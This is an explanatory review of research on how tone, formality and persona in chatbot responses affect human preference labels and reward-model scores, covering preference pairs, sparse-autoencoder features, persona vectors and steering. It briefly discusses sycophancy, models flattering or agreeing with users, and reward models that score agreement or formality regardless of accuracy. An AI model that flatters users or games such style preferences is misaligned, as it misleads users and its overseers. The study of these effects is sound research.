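# Do tone, formality and persona raise or lower human preference scores? Finding, naming and testing the features in model responses

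## The question and the ideas it rests on

Developers train chat assistants partly on human comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use thousands of these picks to move a language model towards responses that people prefer. The best-known form of this preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because raters judge the whole response, their picks can reward its manner as well as its content. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style. Researchers study which features of manner, including tone, formality and persona, raise or lower preference scores, and what evidence would show it.

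Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. A formal reply might read, "Cooked rice may be frozen for up to one month. It should be cooled within one hour and reheated until steaming hot." A casual one might read, "Sure, you can freeze it for up to a month. Cool it within an hour and reheat it till it's steaming hot." The replies give the same advice and are both 22 words long. If raters keep choosing one of them, neither the advice nor the length explains the preference.

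### From choices to scores

The two rice replies and a label for the one the rater preferred make up a preference pair. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) divide a dataset of such pairs into the prompts people wrote, the responses models generated, and the labels. All three matter for a question about style. For example, if both responses to every prompt are equally formal, the labels can't reveal a preference about formality, however many there are. Movva and colleagues therefore separate a dataset's measurable preferences (the features that differ within its pairs) from its expressed preferences (the features that predict which response won).

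A reward model turns the choices into numbers. In the usual construction, as Lambert describes it, developers take a language model and add a small layer that computes a weighted sum of the model's last internal state. The output is one score for the prompt and response together. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

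P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If the formal rice reply scores 1.2 and the casual one 0.7, the difference is 0.5, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the formal reply is 62%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, and the added constant could differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the pairs alone give no basis for comparing the scores of a reply about rice and a reply about tax law.

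Training adjusts the reward model so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.47 if the rater chose the formal reply and 0.97 if the rater chose the casual one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. An analyst can run the same kind of regression with a measured feature, such as the difference in formality, in place of the reward difference.

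*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores counts, and choices are independent across pairs, with no effects of individual raters. Real data often break these assumptions, and preferences about style are likely to do so. If half of all raters favour the formal rice reply by a score difference of 2 and the other half favour the casual one by as much, the two groups pick the formal reply 88% and 12% of the time, which averages to 50%. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives the replies equal scores, even though every rater prefers one of them.

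### Embeddings, activations and directions

To look for formality across thousands of responses, an analyst needs the text in numerical form. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a whole passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally, layer by layer, as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). An embedding can come from a separate model and works for any response, whoever wrote it. Activations come from the model under study, so they can show what that model represents when it writes or scores a response.

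A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding or activation. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the text's position along the direction. In a made-up example with three-number embeddings, the formal rice reply is (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the casual one is (0.1, 0.2, 0.5). Along the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6), the formal reply is at 0.96 and the casual one at 0.38, a gap of 0.58. Movva and colleagues use the difference between the two embeddings in a pair, which removes much of what the responses share, here the rice and the freezer. The scoring layer of a reward model is also a direction, in the model's last internal state. A feature raises the score if its direction points broadly the same way as the scoring layer's.

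The arithmetic alone does not show that a direction stands for formality. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves, is one way to find candidate directions without naming them beforehand. The encoder converts the input list into a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the input by adding up one direction per active feature, each scaled by its value. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a training objective that penalises both the error in the rebuilt list and the total size of the feature values, so the network has to account for each text with few features. If a dataset contains many pairs like the rice replies, one feature may come to track the formal-casual difference.

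Researchers attach a short description to each feature after finding it. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out features in Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model, including one described as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and another as "Negation or disagreement". The joking feature looks related to tone, but the description alone cannot show whether it responds to a joking manner or to talk about pranks.

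### Tone, formality and persona

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, note that people use the words *personality*, *character*, *tone*, *style* and *vibe* with overlapping meanings when they describe language models. An analysis therefore needs narrower terms.

Tone is the attitude a response conveys, such as warm, neutral, confident or joking. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one begins by acknowledging that the situation sounds stressful. Formality is the register of the language, from slang and contractions to polished prose. A persona descriptor is a phrase for the kind of speaker a response sounds like, such as "a blunt expert" or "a cheerful friend". It describes how the text reads, whatever the prompt asked for, and so differs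 from persona assignment, in which a prompt tells the model whom to play.

Formality is the easiest of the three to count, though *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) finds no unified definition of it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) use six markers: words of Latin origin, long words, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, passive constructions, phrases that attribute a claim to a source, and contractions, which count against formality. They also found that models given only a question wrote in a register close to that of their news articles and school essays. The casual rice reply is therefore probably the one that departs from a model's default.

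Formality also comes in degrees. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (2011) reports that people agreed very poorly when earlier researchers asked for a yes-or-no judgement without instructions, and uses a five-point scale instead. Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, show that the share of sentences judged formal depends heavily on the standard used. They re-examined GYAFC, a corpus in which people had rewritten informal sentences from Yahoo Answers to make them formal. A conventional classifier accepted 91.1% of the roughly 100,000 "formal" sentences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied stricter criteria to a sample of 1,000 and accepted 98. That second figure depends on the researchers' own criteria and on an LLM judge (a language model used as a rater), so it does not prove that nine in ten sentences are mislabelled. The rewriters had made sentences more formal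 than the originals, which is easier than meeting a fixed standard of formality. Relative formality is enough for a preference pair, since one reply only has to be more formal than the other.

Raters may also respond to how well a reply's formality suits the prompt, rather than to how formal it is. Patreucha (2026), in *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)*, subtracts the formality a situation calls for from the formality of the text, and allows a margin on either side. Suppose the rice question calls for 4 on a ten-point scale, the casual reply is at 3 and the formal one is at 8. The casual reply is 1 point too low and the formal one is 4 points too high. In a letter to a court that calls for 9, the same two levels would be 6 points and 1 point too low. Patreucha presents the index as preliminary, without validation against readers' judgements. Even without the index,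 a preference for formality and a preference for the register that suits the prompt predict different choices when prompts call for different levels of formality.

### Where the boundaries are hard to draw

Tone and formality can vary independently, since a formal letter can be warm and a text message cold. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) lists formality, politeness and humour as separate registers. In practice, though, tone and formality tend to change together. The "Sure" that opens the casual rice reply makes it both less formal and a little friendlier, so even a pair written by hand to differ only in formality also differs in tone. One of the features that Movva and colleagues found in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious subjects, is described as both using a neutral, formal tone and avoiding partisan language. A preference for that feature could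 be a preference for any of those qualities.

Persona descriptors raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a persona combines several features. "A blunt expert" combines a tone with a suggestion of knowledge. If the response sounds expert because it contains facts that its rival lacks, the descriptor reflects content. Rewriting the response while keeping its facts the same shows how much of the persona came from manner.

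Formatting is the visual arrangement of a response, such as its headings, lists and bold type. Emojis can count as either formatting or tone. Findeis and colleagues, who sort their 40 traits into categories, put emojis under format, while Movva and colleagues include them in a feature for an informal, expressive tone. Layout can also affect how formality is measured. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (2023) treats text in paragraphs as formal in more cases than text laid out as conversation. If an analyst uses that rule and finds that raters prefer formal responses, the raters may in fact prefer paragraphs.

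Length causes a similar problem. In Yu and colleagues' dataset, which has the same content at each level of formality, formal sentences average 13.8 words and casual ones 10.4. The rice replies are artificially equal in length, but in ordinary data a preference for longer answers will look like a preference for formal ones unless the analysis holds length constant.

Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, is similar to warmth. A reply that opens by praising the question has a friendly tone, but Findeis and colleagues put compliments to the user in the category of engagement and sycophancy, and a friendlier tone in the category of tone. A prompt that contains a mistake helps to separate the two, because a warm reply can still correct the user, while a sycophantic one accepts the mistake.

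Refusal is similar to what the same list calls an avoidant tone. A guarded, balanced discussion of abortion and a refusal to discuss it may both sound cautious, but only the first answers the question. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's raters favoured neutral language but voted against refusals to express an opinion on controversial topics. An analyst who merges the two features could miss both effects.

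Hedges are perhaps the hardest case. Yu and colleagues treat phrases such as "it appears that" as marks of formal writing, while Findeis and colleagues place the admission of uncertainty under reasoning. Either can be right, because "Rice may keep for a month" could be a polite habit of phrasing or an accurate report that the answer depends on the freezer. Only checking the facts can show how much doubt was warranted. The formal rice reply also contains "may", but there it grants permission, so a word count that treats every "may" as a hedge would miscount it.

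### Five claims that need different evidence

The statement that formality raises preference scores contains or suggests several claims:

1. An instrument can detect the feature, so that it ranks the formal rice reply above the casual one and does as well on new pairs.
2. The description is right: "formal language" is what the feature tracks, and not, say, the absence of "you".
3. The feature predicts preference, in that the more formal response wins more often in some dataset, with length and other known factors held constant.
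4. The feature causes preference, so that rewriting a response to be more formal, with all else unchanged, changes how often raters choose it.
5. Training on the preference shifts the model, which then writes more formally than it did before.

Detection has to be checked against people's judgements. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023), for instance, uses a classifier that scores each comment's formality from 0 to 1, which is useful only to the extent that readers would rank the comments the same way. Testing a feature's description requires unseen examples. In the procedure that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes, an LLM judge writes the description and then uses it to predict which new texts activate the feature. A feature can pass the detection test but fail the description test if it sorts the pairs reliably for a reason nobody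 has identified in words.

The association between tone and preference can reverse from one dataset to another, so no single answer holds for all raters and settings. Movva and colleagues found that informal language raised a response's chance of winning by 7 percentage points in data from Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. The two datasets differ in their raters, prompts and sources of responses, so this comparison cannot establish which difference causes the reversal.

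An association also does not establish a cause. If the formal responses in a dataset come mostly from a stronger model that makes fewer errors, formality will predict the winner even if raters care only about errors. Movva and colleagues state that they cannot be sure their features affect raters' choices, and Findeis and colleagues give the same caution about the word "encouraged".

The claim about training can hold even if the causal claim does not, because a model can learn a feature that does not cause preference, as Movva and colleagues point out. If formality accompanied accuracy in the training pairs, a reward model could score formality highly, and preference tuning could then make answers more formal but no more accurate. Formality may also cause raters to prefer a reply without training changing the model's register, either because few of the pairs differed in formality or because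 the model already wrote formally.

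## Learning features from the differences between paired responses

A preference about tone can show up in the labels only if the two responses in a pair differ in tone, so the way developers generate responses limits what anyone can learn from those labels.

### Where tone differs within pairs

Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of human comparisons, received the same instruction to start a conversation about values with a chatbot, but they compared responses from different sources. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Each response was an independent sample from one of those models at a high temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random).

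Community Alignment uses a single model from Meta's Llama family. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than models' responses do. They therefore prompted the model to give answers that express different values. According to the paper's 2025 version, the first turn of each conversation offered three of these answers and one that the model wrote by default.

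Movva and colleagues found that PRISM and Community Alignment can measure quite different things. PRISM's responses differ in style, in tone and in whether the model answers at all. Its paired responses differ in whether they use a neutral, formal tone in 10% of pairs, and in whether they use a neutral, informational tone without personal opinions in 24%. Community Alignment's responses differ mostly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury, sustainability or tradition. Their style stays fairly constant, except that 16% of pairs pair prose with a list.

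If an analysis of Community Alignment finds no preference about warmth, the most likely reason is that the pairs rarely differ in warmth. PRISM's responses do vary in tone, but partly because they come from 21 models that also differ in knowledge and skill, which makes the effect of tone hard to isolate. To study tone, a developer could borrow from both designs by prompting one model for the same answer in several tones.

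Movva and colleagues also analysed five other datasets. LMArena collects votes from people who compare chatbots on a website. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. The last two are the training mixture for Tulu 3, an open language model, and a collection of Reddit comments with their upvotes. In PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Reddit data, some of the features that the researchers could describe reliably concern formal or informal language, but none do in the remaining four datasets.

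A feature can be missing from such a list even when the responses sometimes differ in it. The list for LMArena has no feature for informal tone, but when the researchers asked an LLM judge to look directly for an informal, expressive tone, it found enough cases in LMArena's pairs to estimate a preference. An analyst with a particular question about tone should therefore check for it directly as well as reading the learned list.

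### From two embeddings to a signed feature

Movva and colleagues call their method WIMHF, after the title of their paper. It turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI embedding model, and subtracts one list from the other. In the made-up example with three-number embeddings, the formal rice reply was (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the casual one was (0.1, 0.2, 0.5), so the difference is (0.8, 0, −0.1). The middle number is 0 because it was the same for both replies.

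The researchers leave the prompt out of the embeddings. Including it did not consistently improve their predictions of raters' choices. They suggest that a response often reveals the relevant part of the prompt, such as when it opens by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000.

A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild the differences from a small set of features. If d is the difference between the embeddings, the network computes

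z = the strongest values in W·d, with all others set to 0

d̂ = V·z

Here W holds the encoder's weights, V holds the decoder's weights, z is the list of feature values and d̂ is the rebuilt difference (constant terms left out). WIMHF uses 32 features, and about four of them are active for a typical pair.

WIMHF limits the number of active features with a rule called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number per pair, whereas some SAEs penalise large values. In a batch of 100 pairs, the network keeps the strongest 400 of 3,200 feature values, an average of four per pair. It might keep seven for a pair whose responses differ in many ways and one for a pair whose responses are nearly identical. After training, the network applies a learned threshold to each pair, which again leaves about four active features on average.

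The SAE also has a Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls. Its training loss is

L = L₈ + L₃₂

where L₈ is the error when the network rebuilds the difference from the first eight features alone, and L₃₂ is the error when it uses all 32. The first eight have to do a passable job by themselves, which pushes them towards broad differences. The other 24 can add detail.

The last design choice is to keep negative feature values. A standard SAE sets them to zero, but Movva and colleagues removed that step. Along the direction used for the rice replies, (0.8, 0, 0.6), the difference has a value of +0.58 if the formal reply is response A and −0.58 if it is response B. A standard SAE would turn −0.58 into 0, the same value as for two replies that don't differ in formality. The researchers found that standard SAEs waste capacity by learning each concept twice, once for its presence in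 A and once for its presence in B; with signed values, one feature covers both cases.

A feature's sign shows how response A compares with response B. A positive value on a formality feature means that A is more formal than B, but both could be full of slang.

None of these steps uses the labels, so a developer can generate some responses, train the SAE and see which preferences the pairs could measure before paying any raters. An LLM describes each feature, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions fail a test on unseen pairs. They use the labels only after this, in a regression that relates the remaining features to raters' choices.

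### Why 32 features are enough, and what more would do

Thirty-two features is very few for an SAE. Researchers who use SAEs to study a language model's internals often need tens of thousands, because the model must represent whatever concepts occur in a huge body of text. The difference between two answers to the same prompt involves a much narrower range of concepts, because subtraction removes much of what the answers share.

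Movva and colleagues tested SAEs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. As the number rose from 32 to 128, the share of features that were both reliably described and distinct from the others fell from 39.3% to 29.2%. Prediction of raters' choices did not improve. (A separate test in the same appendix gives 18 distinct, reliably described features out of 32, or 56%. That does not match the 39.3%, so the decline is a safer finding than the level.)

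*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* explains that when training limits the number of active features, a large SAE can split a broad concept into specific features, or a specific feature can absorb part of a broad one. For example, a formality feature might split into one for missing contractions and another for Latinate words. A separate feature for formal refusals might also activate on those refusals in place of the general formality feature. An analyst would then have several partial measures of formality, each based on fewer pairs, and might find no clear effect for any of them.

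An SAE with too few features, by contrast, merges separate qualities. On PRISM, for example, one feature combines formal tone with non-partisan language, and a larger SAE might separate the two. On Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. The smaller setting is a sensible start for surveying a dataset, but someone who needs to tell joking from friendliness has good reason to try a larger one and sort out the duplicates.

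The features also need to reappear when the analysis is repeated. The researchers reran WIMHF on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, and separately with a different random starting point, and found similar features each time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one dataset and the researchers judged the similarity by eye. The matched examples they print concern refusals, clarifying questions and harm, and they did not test whether tone features are equally stable.

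### How much of raters' choices the features predict

Movva and colleagues tested how much the features capture by using them to predict which response won. They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives response A a higher score in a random pair it won than in a random pair it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

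To estimate the best achievable result, they fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They also fitted a regression to all 1,536 numbers in the embedding difference. The last column below shows the SAE's gain over 0.5 as a fraction of the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embedding difference | Reward model | SAE's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
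| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

Across these five datasets, the SAE features average 0.672 and the reward model averages 0.766. The mean of the five shares is 67%. This is a strong result for a method with about four active features per pair, but the shares vary widely between datasets.

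On LMArena the 32 features do nearly as well as the reward model, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what it can predict. The table shows a gap of 0.202 between the SAE and the reward model on HH-RLHF. The full embedding difference closes only 0.060 of that gap, so even an SAE that lost nothing from the embeddings would still leave 0.142. On Reddit the gap is more evenly split, with 0.053 between the SAE and the embeddings and 0.063 between the embeddings and the reward model.

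Movva and colleagues suggest that the missing part includes information that depends on the prompt, such as whether a response answers the question correctly. One of their tests on HH-RLHF supports this: the AUC from embeddings rose from 0.647 to 0.674 when they added terms that combine the prompt with the response.

A feature that measures only which response is more formal could fail to capture a preference for the register that suits the prompt. If raters want formal replies to legal questions and casual replies to small talk, the two effects could cancel out across the dataset. A weak result for formality on a dataset like HH-RLHF therefore doesn't rule out such a preference.

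The 32 features include refusals, topics and the amount of concrete advice as well as style, so LMArena's 93% doesn't measure how much style matters there. The reward model is also an imperfect ceiling. A larger model with 8 billion parameters reached 68.7% accuracy on Community Alignment, compared with 68.6% for the smaller one, which suggests that size was not the main limit. This comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from raters who would choose differently on another day.

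### PCA and supervised methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and simpler way to get features from embeddings than an SAE. It finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Every component has a value for every pair, so a component can easily mix refusal, length and tone. Each SAE feature is active for only some pairs, and those pairs are more likely to share something we can name.

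*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared five methods, each producing 32 features, on 27,734 response pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. The methods predicted the choices of three LLM judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), so the AUC figures measure how predictable those judges are, and human raters may differ.

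| Method | Features with a reliable description, out of 32 | AUC across the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63–0.67 |
| SAE on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61–0.66 |
| SAE with 128 features, then the 32 most predictive | 7–17 | 0.63–0.67 |
| PCA on a supervised network | 0–4 | 0.81–0.84 |
| SAE on a supervised network | 4–6 | 0.81–0.84 |

PCA predicts slightly better than the SAE but yields fewer than a quarter as many describable features. Movva and colleagues found much the same on human preference data. Averaged over their seven datasets, 19.6 of 32 SAE features had reliable descriptions, compared with 4.9 for PCA and 12.7 for the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most.

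The supervised methods begin with a neural network that learns to predict the judge's choice. The network scores each response, and its last layer before the score contains 32 numbers. PCA or an SAE then extracts features from that layer. For GPT-5.1, this raised the AUC from 0.63, the best result without supervision, to 0.81, but at most six features had a description that passed testing.

Wedgwood and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that judgements depend on embeddings in a strongly nonlinear way. That may be true, but some of the gain could come from the prompt, which their supervised network receives and the methods based on embedding differences do not. A nonlinear network given only the responses would make the comparison cleaner.

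The poor descriptions are less surprising, because the supervised network learns only to produce a good score. Nothing in its training encourages each of the 32 numbers to stand for one idea, so a single number could combine warmth, accuracy and relevance, since all three make a response more likely to win.

For a study of tone, the SAE on embedding differences is the better tool for finding candidate features. It can also find features that raters don't care about, which a method trained on their choices is unlikely to represent. An analyst needs these features to tell whether raters were indifferent to humour or humour never varied between paired responses. A supervised model is still useful for measuring how much the candidates leave out.

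Another option is to ask a language model to propose reasons for raters' choices, without using embeddings. In Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), an earlier method from Findeis and colleagues, a model reads individual pairs and suggests principles, which are then grouped and tested. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from ICAI and WIMHF on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features predicted the label, against 28 of ICAI's 50. When both sets were put in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21, so each method found something the other missed. ICAI produced broader principles and missed LMArena's preference for Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, eight of ICAI's features predicted the label in the joint regression, against four of WIMHF's.

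### Preparing a dataset

Both research groups removed questions with one correct answer before looking for features. Accuracy is likely to decide most choices on a maths problem, and embeddings probably don't record whether the answer is right. One line in the appendix to WIMHF says the filter removes subjective questions, but the main text makes clear that the reverse was intended. Wedgwood and colleagues told their filtering model to exclude requests for factual information, so the rice question would probably be removed too. A preference about tone in conversations that call for opinion or advice may therefore not carry over to factual answers.

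Many datasets store the chosen response first. If an analyst keeps that order, the label is always "A" and the regression has nothing to predict. Randomly swapping the responses in each pair fixes this, and also keeps a bias towards one position from being mistaken for a preference about tone. This bias can be strong in LLM judges. When Wedgwood and colleagues randomised the order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response 61.2% of the time.

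Movva and colleagues use tied pairs to train the SAE, since these still show how responses differ, but leave them out of the regression because they don't show which response won. In PRISM, where participants compare up to four responses, they predict only the choice between the highest and lowest ranked and treat the other pairs as ties. For Reddit, they keep a pair only if the preferred comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. They also cap each forum at 1,000 examples so that a few large forums don't determine the features. The PRISM ranking rule and the Reddit upvote rule select clearer choices, so the results may overstate how well the features would predict close ones.

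The number of features should depend partly on the amount of data. *HypotheSAEs*, a software guide for a related method by Movva, Peng and colleagues, suggests 64 features for about 1,000 texts, 256 for 10,000 and 1,024 for 100,000. Those figures are for single texts, which vary far more than the differences between paired responses, so they are too high a starting point for preference pairs. The guide's advice to check for a signal first applies to both single texts and pairs. If a simple regression on the embeddings can't predict the label at all on unseen data, an SAE trained on the same embeddings is unlikely to help.

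Measuring the effect of a rare feature requires a large dataset, however well the SAE works. If a formality feature is active in 10% of pairs, as in PRISM, a dataset of 2,000 pairs has only about 200 in which formality differs. An estimate of how often the more formal response wins then has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With 20,000 pairs, the margin falls to about 2 points.

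## Finding directions inside language models and reward models

Movva and colleagues learn their features from a separate embedding model. Researchers can also use a model's own activations to test whether a chat model has an internal direction for formality and whether a reward model's score rises along it. They can start from a trait described in words and prompt a model to show it, or they can train an SAE on the activations and see which features it learns.

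### From a described trait to a direction

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, apply the same recipe to four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Impoliteness and humour are matters of tone. The recipe has five steps:

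1. Describe the trait in words and write a rubric for scoring it.
2. Write instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction.
3. Have an LLM judge score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that fail on either.
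4. At one layer of the model, average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses.
5. Subtract the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait.

*SYNC* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several personas, explains the averaging. A persona appears across a whole response rather than in any single token, and the mean difference cancels whatever the two sides share, as subtracting paired embeddings does. A quality that always accompanies formality does not cancel, so if the formal instructions also produce longer replies, the direction will contain length as well as formality.

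### Projection and steering in three numbers

Suppose that formal responses have a mean activation of (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) at some layer and casual ones have a mean of (0.5, 1.0, 2.5). The difference is (1.5, 0, −2.0), which has length 2.5. Dividing by the length gives the direction

v = (0.6, 0, −0.8)

If the formal rice reply has the activation (1.0, 3.0, 0.5), its projection onto v is 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the casual one has (0.5, 3.0, 2.0), its projection is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 2.0 = −1.3. The formal reply lies 1.5 units further along the direction.

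Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model generates text. Adding 2v to the casual activation gives (1.7, 3.0, 0.4), which has a projection onto v of 0.7. The middle number, which might stand for the topic of rice, stays the same. The later layers use the altered numbers, which makes the model more likely to produce formal words.

The right amount to add depends on the size of a model's activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore use

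h ← h + c · μ · v

where h is the activation, μ is the typical length of activations at that layer and c is the strength of the push. If μ is 4, a strength of 0.5 adds 2v.

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a model steered along a formality direction opened an email inviting a friend to dinner with "Hey" at the informal end and "Dear" at the formal end. Steering images towards formality with the same direction produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry. The direction therefore seems to cover formal things and occasions as well as formal language, which is broader than the register that an analyst of preference pairs wants to measure.

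Steering a model too strongly damages its text. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) includes one formal output, at strength 3, that begins "Upon having ascertained the requisite degree of familiarity" and another, at strength 4, that begins "Upon having having having". Raters would reject the second output regardless of how they felt about formality.

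### Personas and the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extended the approach from single traits to whole characters. They prompted three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, including editors, jesters and ghosts. Combining five prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per role. The researchers discarded responses that failed to show the role, averaged the activations for each role, and ran PCA on the averages.

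The leading component was nearly the same in all three models. At one end are characters such as bards and ghosts, and at the other are evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary replies lie close to the consultants. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the mean activation of ordinary replies minus the mean across the roles. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the leading component is above 0.71. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

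Formality is less prominent. Gemma's second component runs from informal roles, such as bartender and podcaster, to systematic ones, such as theorist and summariser. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals. Formality may therefore be among the main differences between personas in one model but not in another. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the end they associate with the assistant included *calm* and *methodical*, and the other end included *flippant* and *bitter*. These traits are close to what raters might call tone.

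Steering along the axis changes the content of a response as well as its manner. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen ordinarily replied that Alibaba had developed it. After steering away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. If raters disliked Qwen's São Paulo reply, the reason could be the false biography rather than the persona.

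Conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature also moved all three models away from the assistant end, while coding and writing tasks kept them near it. An embedding of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the next reply's position. Comparing projections across prompts would therefore mix persona with topic, but much of this problem goes away within a preference pair, because both responses answer the same prompt.

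### Persona vectors as a guide to training

Researchers also use persona vectors to monitor fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) and to filter training data. Lu and colleagues, citing Chen and colleagues, say that training can shift a model's character along these directions, often in unexpected ways.

The same projection can help predict, before training, how preference data will shift a model. An analyst projects the chosen and rejected responses in each pair onto a formality direction and averages the differences. If the chosen responses lie 0.3 units higher on average, preference tuning on those pairs would probably make the model more formal. If a developer instead trains the model only to imitate the chosen responses, the analyst should compare them with the model's own replies to the same prompts. If those replies are already more formal than the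 chosen responses, imitation could make the model less formal. The average difference cannot show how far the model will move, because that also depends on how long training lasts and what else the pairs reward.

Such a comparison needs a direction that keeps its meaning as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training checkpoints. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final versions but still steered the finished chat model. The humour vector was an exception and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

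The effect of steering also changed between later stages of training. After the model was trained on example answers, only the impoliteness vector became weaker. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that uses pairs of answers without a separate reward model. These results measure how much steering at a fixed strength changes the model's replies, so they don't show how polite its replies became without steering.

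### Whether a reward model uses the direction

A direction that makes a chat model write formally may have no effect on a reward model's score. Suppose a scoring layer multiplies the three numbers in the rice example by (0.4, 1.0, 0.3) and adds the results. Steering the casual reply by 2v adds 1.2 to the first number and subtracts 1.6 from the third, so the score doesn't change (0.48 − 0.48 = 0). With weights of (0.5, 1.0, 0), the same steering raises the score by 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the steered reply then has a 65% chance of being preferred to the original.

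In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) made this comparison in two open reward models built on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward has a single scoring layer. ArmoRM combines scores for 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 scoring directions. For each of six concepts, Nadaf extracted a direction from contrasting examples, measured its cosine similarity with the scoring direction, then added varying amounts of it to the activations and recorded the change in score per unit added.

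| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: score change | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

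Formality raises the score in both models. In raw score, the effect is about 200 times larger in Skywork, which also uses a much larger scale. Across Nadaf's four test categories, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses is about 6.4 in Skywork and 0.06 in ArmoRM. One unit of formality therefore raises the score by about 13% of that gap in Skywork and 6% in ArmoRM.

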